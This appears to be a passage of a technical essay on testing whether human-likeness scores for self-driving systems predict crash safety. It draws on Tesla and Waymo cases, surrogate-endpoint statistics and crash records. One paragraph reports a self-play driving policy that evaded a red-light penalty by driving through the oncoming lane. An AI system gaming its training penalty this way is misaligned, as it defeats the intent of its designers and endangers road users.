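An anchor removes rare mistakes much more easily than common violations. Suppose 99.5% of drivers roll through a stop sign, and a policy does so only 1% of the time. The KL divergence is 4.55, about three times the penalty for no longer waiting at the gap. Rolling through an empty intersection seldom causes a simulated crash, so stopping does not earn enough reward to offset that penalty, and the developer has to add a rule that requires stopping.

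Tesla, the American carmaker, once added the opposite rule. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, covers 53,822 vehicles with the trial version of its Full Self-Driving software. A feature called "rolling stop" let them pass through all-way-stop intersections at up to 5.6 mph. It worked only under seven conditions:

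- The driver had enabled it in the settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the intersection had a limit of 30 mph or less.

Tesla released the rolling-stop feature in October 2020. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it decided to disable it through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, but the report does not include the number of rolling stops the cars had made, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

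This was a programmed violation. Engineers had written down the conditions under which the car would roll, anyone could read them, and Tesla could switch the behaviour off. The conditions were probably stricter than those many human drivers apply. The feature would still have scored well on realism, and under the sorting procedure it would have counted as a violation whatever its crash record.

When Tesla demonstrated version 12 of the software in 2023, the car made a rolling stop that it had learned, slowing at an intersection but crossing the stop marking without halting. InsideEVs reports that this version had almost none of the more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code in version 11. Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla said that, in the company's data, only 0.5% of people fully stop at stop signs. According to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, the company had trained the system to obey the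 signs because regulators insisted. No line of code contained the habit, so Tesla had to train against it and then check whether the training had worked, and at this intersection the car still failed to stop.

The same behaviour can arise without any human example. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 117 stop-sign violations by their self-play policy, and in 62% of them the policy had nobody to yield to. Like people, it had learned that stopping at an empty intersection wastes time. In another 24% it yielded, but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. A rolling stop therefore doesn't prove that a system copied a human error. The developer can test whether it did by retraining a smaller version on data without rolling stops. If the behaviour persists, something other than those examples produced it, such as the reward.

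Human examples might have prevented one of the policy's stranger violations. Training penalised it for crossing a red-light line, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection, and the policy sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. Few drivers would do that, so an anchor to human driving would have penalised the manoeuvre heavily.

### Violations in current systems

Tesla still relies on human examples. Tesla's *Article 39*, a document on the European approval of its supervised system, describes a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". The document lists this approach among the system's incompatibilities with UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver-assistance systems.

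In an investigation that began in 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla about complaints involving wrong-way signs, cars that went straight on from turn-only lanes and cars that turned from lanes reserved for through traffic. People do all these things, but the request does not attribute them to human data. The same manoeuvre could come from a perception error, such as failing to read a lane arrow, or from a violation copied from people, such as skipping a queue, and an outside observer could not tell which.

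In February 2023, months before version 12 was demonstrated, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars (Fortune, 2023). The recall notice already described cars that went straight on from turn-only lanes and did not stop completely, which is further evidence against a simple explanation. The later network may have learned similar behaviour from people, but the complaints alone are not enough to show that it did.

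### When assertiveness helps

Waymo's cars are a harder case because the company deliberately made them less polite. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, who says the cars had to become "confidently assertive" before the company could expand in San Francisco. Ludwick argues that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

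The argument is sound for conventions. Drivers take turns at a four-way stop, and a car that goes promptly on its turn is easier to predict than one that always waves others ahead and holds up everyone behind it. But the argument doesn't cover everything Bindley describes. She saw a Waymo set off from a four-way stop together with the car beside it so that it didn't have to wait its turn, which breaks the convention that makes assertiveness useful.

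Ludwick gives the example of a delivery truck that blocks the lane. A car may not cross a double yellow line, but it should not obstruct traffic either, and a person would drive around the truck. Because these two rules conflict, a developer can reasonably state an exception, with conditions such as a clear view of the oncoming lane. Bindley also reports that police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, but nobody offered a similar reason for that violation. A resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that rolled through a stop, though the company says its cars are designed to stop fully. These accounts don't show that the cars learned the violations from human data.

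In data up to June 2026, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This figure combines several cities and many versions of the software, so it does not show whether the change to assertive driving made the cars safer or less safe.

Comparing the same intersections before and after the update would be more informative. For each turn or merge, the evaluator could record how long the Waymo delayed the traffic behind it and how hard drivers with priority had to brake. Shorter delays with no extra braking would mean the car had started using gaps that people normally use. If drivers with priority braked harder, the car would be saving time by taking their right of way.

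## Testing whether a human-likeness score predicts safety

Evaluators want to know how often people crash and get hurt. Hard braking by other drivers is an indirect measure of this, and a human-likeness score is even less direct. Medical researchers call such measures surrogate endpoints and have developed ways to test them before relying on them. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, for example, examines whether multiple sclerosis patients' relapses in the first year of treatment can stand in for lasting disability at two years.

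### The Prentice criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the best-known test in 1989. In driving, the treatment is a change to the driving system, the surrogate is the human-likeness score and the true endpoint is the crash rate. Researchers usually check four conditions:

1. The change reduces crashes.
2. The change raises the score.
3. The score and the crash rate are correlated.
4. After adjustment for the score, the change has no remaining effect on crashes.

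The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose an update halves a vehicle's crash rate. If trips with the same score had 3 crashes per million miles before the update and 1.5 after it, the update prevents crashes in a way that the score doesn't measure, perhaps by helping the vehicle detect pedestrians sooner at night.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard, because the surrogate has to account for the whole effect of the treatment. Human-likeness is especially unlikely to meet it, since an automated vehicle can avoid crashes in ways that don't make it more human-like, such as never being distracted by a phone. The usual statistical check is also too easy to pass in a small study, because a score passes if the remaining effect is not statistically significant, and with few crashes it seldom will be. The criteria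 are therefore more useful for finding what a score misses than for validating it.

### Correlation across encounters and across systems

Later methods estimate how well a surrogate predicts the outcome. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe this association at two levels. Patients with better surrogate results may live longer, and across trials, treatments that improve the surrogate more may also extend life more. According to British guidance they quote, the association across patients is not enough by itself.

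For vehicles, the equivalent levels are encounters and systems. An invented example with two driving systems shows how they can disagree:

| System | Encounters with human-like driving | Conflicts per 1,000 human-like encounters | Conflicts per 1,000 other encounters | Conflicts per 1,000 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |
| B | 60% | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |

Within each system, the more human-like encounters are safer, but system B drives less like a person than system A and has fewer conflicts. A developer who studied only system A's encounters would conclude that human-likeness predicts safety, and would then choose system A, which has more conflicts.

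Within a single system, difficult situations can produce a correlation between low human-likeness scores and danger. When a truck swerves into the lane, any vehicle will brake and steer in unusual ways, and it will also be in danger. The truck causes both, so making the braking look more typical would not make the vehicle safer. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* about methods that treat statistically rare driving as risky, since a rare arrangement of vehicles can be safe and a common one dangerous.

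### Naming the claim and the outcome

The evaluator first writes down the claim to be tested, because the same score can support different claims. If the claim is that realistic traffic gives valid test results, the evaluator compares simulators, and the outcome is the difference between each simulator's predicted crash rate and the real one. If the claim is that human-like vehicles are safer, the evaluator compares driving systems, and the outcome is their rate of crashes or conflicts.

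The safety outcome used to test a human-likeness score must not already be part of that score. Collisions and road departures make up half the weight of WOSAC's realism score, so a correlation between that score and simulated collisions arises partly because the score already includes them. The evaluator can remove those features from the score, or measure collisions in a separate test with different traffic.

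Fleet and human crash rates also need to be in the same units. Waymo points out that in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the human rate of crashes per mile would make a fleet that drove exactly as safely as people look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

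### Gathering enough systems

The number of systems limits what a correlation can show, however many scenes each system drives. These are the smallest rank correlations, positive or negative, that are significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test:

| Number of systems | Smallest significant rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.36 |

With eight systems, a correlation of 0.74 has an approximate 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.95, so the score could be nearly useless or excellent. If the true correlation is 0.5, a study of eight systems will detect it only about one time in five. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 four times in five takes about 31 systems, and detecting one of 0.7 at the same rate takes about 15.

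Versions of one system do not count as separate systems when testing whether a score predicts safety. Cornelisse and colleagues tested five versions of the imitation model SMART, trained on amounts of human driving that ranged from ten minutes to 52 days. The at-fault collision rate in replayed traffic fell with each increase in data, from 25.0% to 12.5%, 6.9%, 3.3% and finally 1.6%. Across these five versions, the amount of human data and the collision rate have a perfect rank correlation of −1. Adding one policy trained by pure self-play, which used no human data and had a collision rate of 2.1%, weakens the correlation to −0.43. The amount of data is not a realism score, but a realism score's correlation with safety can weaken in the same way if it has been tested on only one family of models.

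The systems also have to differ in human-likeness by more than the score's margin of error. The top five or six entries on the WOSAC leaderboard would be a poor choice because their scores are nearly equal. A mix of rule-based planners, imitation models and self-play policies from different developers would be better.

### Correlating the score with the outcome

Chance variation in measured outcomes weakens their observed correlation with a human-likeness score. If chance accounts for half of the variation in measured crash rates between systems, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.57, which is not statistically significant with eight systems.

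Reducing that uncertainty on real roads takes a great deal of driving. Suppose one system has 3 crashes per million miles and another has half as many. An evaluator needs about 15 million miles from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the second system has only 20% fewer crashes, the evaluator needs about 117 million miles from each.

A system that has driven n miles without a crash still has an uncertain crash rate. If its true rate is r per mile, the chance of driving that far without a crash is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

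In July 2026, the news site Electrek put Tesla's total driverless distance at 380,000 miles. Even if the cars had no police-reportable crashes over that distance, the upper limit on their crash rate would be 7.9 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 3.48 per million miles in Austin, where Tesla started its service, so even a record without such crashes could not show that the cars were safer than human drivers.

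The required mileage is much higher for fatal crashes. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash before the upper limit on its fatal crash rate fell to that level.

### Changing only human-likeness

Human-likeness and safety can still be correlated across systems because better-funded developers build vehicles that are both more human-like and safer. The evaluator therefore needs an experiment that varies how human-like a single system is and holds everything else constant.

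The human-data anchor changed the self-play policy's speed as well as its gaps and yielding, which makes their effects hard to separate. Comparing this policy with a version that has a speed penalty instead of the anchor would separate them, as long as both versions drive at the same average speed. Testing several anchor strengths is better than testing two, because a real effect should usually grow with anchor strength, at least up to a point.

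A useful control is to raise the score by changing only harmless aspects of driving style. The developer could make the vehicle's lane position and small speed variations more human-like while leaving its gaps, yielding and average speed unchanged. If the score rises but conflicts do not fall, a high score could come from style that has no safety benefit.

Such experiments are practical in simulation. About 2,300 scenes per version give the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in collisions from 2% to 1% of scenes. The developer should also train each version several times from different random starting points, because a good result might come from one lucky training run, and testing that run on more scenes would not rule this out.

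### Repeating the test after optimisation

Developers change what a human-likeness score means when they train on it. They will find the easiest ways to raise it, and these may be unrelated to the reasons it once predicted safety. Suppose that among systems built without the score, each increase of 0.01 goes with 10% fewer conflicts. If a developer then trains a system on the score and its score rises by 0.03, the earlier relation predicts about 27% fewer conflicts. The evaluator has to measure whether conflicts fell by that much.

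This applies directly to WOSAC, since developers trained several of the leading simulators on its realism score. A correlation measured on the 2023 entries would be weak evidence about those simulators. The evaluator should repeat the comparison with systems optimised for the score, and hold back some scenes and one safety measure from the developers.

### Fixing a threshold

Weir and Taylor describe a practical way to set a pass mark, the surrogate threshold effect. This is the smallest improvement in the surrogate that lets one conclude the true outcome has also improved.

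Suppose past comparisons between systems predict that a gain of 0.03 in the score will reduce conflicts by 27%, with a 95% prediction interval from no change to a 47% reduction. The threshold is then 0.03, because with a smaller gain, the interval would include an increase in conflicts. For comparison, the best published WOSAC score is 0.005 above that of plain SMART. The evaluator should fix the threshold before seeing the new system's results. The evaluator should also use an interval for predicting one new system, which is wider than an interval for the average relationship between score and conflicts.

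### How well near-crashes predict crashes

Near-crashes and time-to-collision (TTC) values, which evaluators use in place of crashes, are also surrogates. Checking a human-likeness score against them can therefore leave two uncertain steps, one from the score to these surrogates and one from the surrogates to injuries.

*From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which tests hard braking as an indicator of crash risk, cites two principles for judging whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes. The two should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) examined this relationship in *Task 3-Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, using the 100-Car study, an early American recording of everyday driving. They concluded that near-crashes are useful for assessing risk when a study has too few crashes, although including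 them biases the estimates.

The ratio of near-crashes to crashes varies greatly between studies. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* used 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes from the 100-Car data, or about 11 to 1. *Crashing Left vs. Right* reports 2,272 near-crashes and 1,465 crashes in the later and larger SHRP2 study, or about 1.6 to 1. Part of the difference must come from definitions, since SHRP2 counted any contact, and even a tyre leaving the road, as a crash. Applying the 100-Car ratio to SHRP2's near-crashes would have predicted about 200 crashes, a seventh of the actual number.

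Some kinds of near-crash are also better surrogates for crashes than others. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* found a severe discrepancy in the 100-Car data involving near-crashes where the recorded car almost hit the one ahead. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* supports using near-crashes as surrogates specifically for events of high and moderate severity.

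*Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) used a version of TTC that allows for sideways movement to count risky moments in 1,472 lane changes, then compared them with recorded crashes on the same stretches of highway. The highest correlation was 0.514, between sideswipe risks and sideswipe crashes, which accounts for about 26% of the variation between road segments. This figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers selected the TTC thresholds that worked best on the same data.

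### Extending near-crashes to crashes

Extreme value theory tries to estimate the crash rate itself from near-crashes alone. The evaluator takes all encounters with a TTC below some threshold, fits a curve to how quickly they become rarer as TTC shrinks, and extends the curve to zero, where the vehicles touch. With the commonest curve, the chance that a conflict below the threshold becomes a crash is:

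R = (1 + ξ·c/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here c is the threshold in seconds, σ describes how widely the conflicts spread below it, and ξ describes the shape of the tail.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) used this method and came close to directly testing whether more human-like traffic predicts crashes better. The study simulated five signalised junctions in Leeds with a learned traffic model and with the Wiedemann model, a standard set of driving rules. The learned model's TTC values were closer to those observed at real junctions (KL divergence of 0.025 against 0.106), as were its speeds (0.096 against 0.292).

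They then compared the predictions with three years of police records. When they fitted each hour of simulation separately and averaged the results, the crash rate predicted from the learned model's conflicts was within the 95% interval of the real one at all five junctions. When they pooled the hours, it was within the interval at three. Neither the Wiedemann model nor the Intelligent Driver Model gave usable predictions at any junction.

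The result is encouraging but weaker than five out of five sounds. The junctions had only 17 crashes in total over three years, so the intervals are very wide, running from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year at two junctions. A guess of 1.2 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals, with an average error of 0.65, hardly worse than the learned model's 0.61. The model did correctly identify the junction with the most crashes, though it predicted 4.25 a year and the real figure was 2.67.

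The method's scaling to a full year also has problems. The simulations represent the weekday morning rush hour, but the calculation applies them to all 8,760 hours of the year, which should make the predictions too high. The printed formula also multiplies R by the number of observation periods in a year but omits the number of conflicts in each period, which would make the predictions too low. Because these errors work in opposite directions, the agreement needs checking with the conflict counts included.

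The extrapolation is sensitive to small changes in ξ. At the junction with the most crashes, the pooled fit has a threshold of 0.8 seconds, σ of 0.21 and ξ of −0.15, which makes about one conflict in 280 a crash. If ξ were −0.20, it would be one in 1,300. At −0.27, the curve would end before reaching zero and crashes would be impossible. Li, Cao and colleagues object that the method depends on such assumptions about the tail, which are hard to verify.

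The learned model's own crashes could not be used to predict real ones. It produced 27 crashes in five simulated hours at one junction (equivalent to more than 47,000 a year), one at another and none at the remaining three. A simulator can therefore be human-like enough to produce plausible conflicts and still be badly wrong about crashes. The study concerns human-driven traffic, so it supports using realistic traffic in tests but does not show that a more human-like automated vehicle is safer.

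### The crash record of driverless fleets

Any score meant to predict vehicle safety must eventually agree with crash records from real roads. The most detailed public record is Waymo's. Waymo's own published comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, independently analysed about 50 million of the earlier miles, although they relied on Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports.

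| Source and outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Ratio to human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable | 64 | 203 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Teoh and colleagues, non-fatal injury | 14 | 75 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Waymo, any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.15–0.21 |
| Waymo, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.18 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.01–0.15 |

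The counts in Waymo's rows were calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals for those rows treat the human rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger. For example, without Waymo's adjustment for unreported human crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, which is still far too large to be due to chance.

Teoh and colleagues' results vary more than the total suggests. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% above the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes. For crashes involving cyclists, the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate was 1.19. This was based on three crashes, and the interval of 0.38 to 3.69 was too wide to show whether Waymo was better or worse. Waymo's larger and later dataset has 9 cyclist injury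 crashes, compared with 65 expected from human drivers.

Injury comparisons also favour vehicles that are often empty. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 31 of Waymo's 64 vehicles were empty, and 81% of the empty vehicles' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied ones. Airbag deployments are less affected by this, and Waymo's data show almost the same reduction in them as in injuries. Rear-end crashes fell much less than the total, as the earlier estimates of struck-from-behind crashes showed.

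Neither source supports a conclusion about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, which gives an upper limit of 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, so only a count of zero or one would be significantly lower. Waymo says it does not yet have enough mileage to test fatalities separately.

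The main limitation for validating a human-likeness score is that these data cover only one company's fleet. They provide a single point, and a correlation can't be calculated until other operators publish their mileage too. Waymo also combines the data from its software releases. If it divided the 183 injury crashes evenly among eight releases, each would have about 23, and the crash rates of two releases would have to differ by a factor of about 1.8 for the difference to be statistically significant.

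### What a report should disclose

Medical researchers now have checklists for trials that use surrogates. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* covers the plan, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* covers the results. A report on human-likeness and safety should similarly state:

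- the exact claim, the safety outcome and its unit
- the human reference, including where and when the data come from
- the version of the score, its weights, and the oracle's and random policy's scores on the same scenes
- who built the systems, the traffic and the score, and who ran and paid for the test
- every system tested, including those left out of the analysis, and which ones share a developer or training data
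- the correlation across systems, with its interval, separately from any correlation across encounters
- what else changed in the experiment on human-likeness, such as speed or road departures
- whether any developer trained or selected a system using the score
- the threshold and the date on which the evaluator fixed it
- miles or scenes driven, and the number of events, including zeros

Suppose a developer tests 20 systems from separate companies in the same simulated traffic and reports that systems with higher human-likeness scores tended to have fewer conflicts (rank correlation −0.62, 95% interval −0.84 to −0.23). Making one system more human-like at the same average speed also reduced its conflicts, and the relation held for systems trained on the score. The developer's new version scores 0.04 higher, which exceeds the threshold of 0.03 set in advance. The developer concludes that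 the new version should have fewer conflicts in this kind of simulated traffic. This conclusion is justified because it covers only the outcome that was tested.

A developer could not show that its vehicle is safer than a human driver by reporting the highest realism score of any system and a million miles without a serious-injury crash. Nothing connects the score to injuries, and a million miles without a serious-injury crash only gives an upper limit of 3 such crashes per million miles, about 14 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. The developer would need more than 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to bring the limit down to the human rate.
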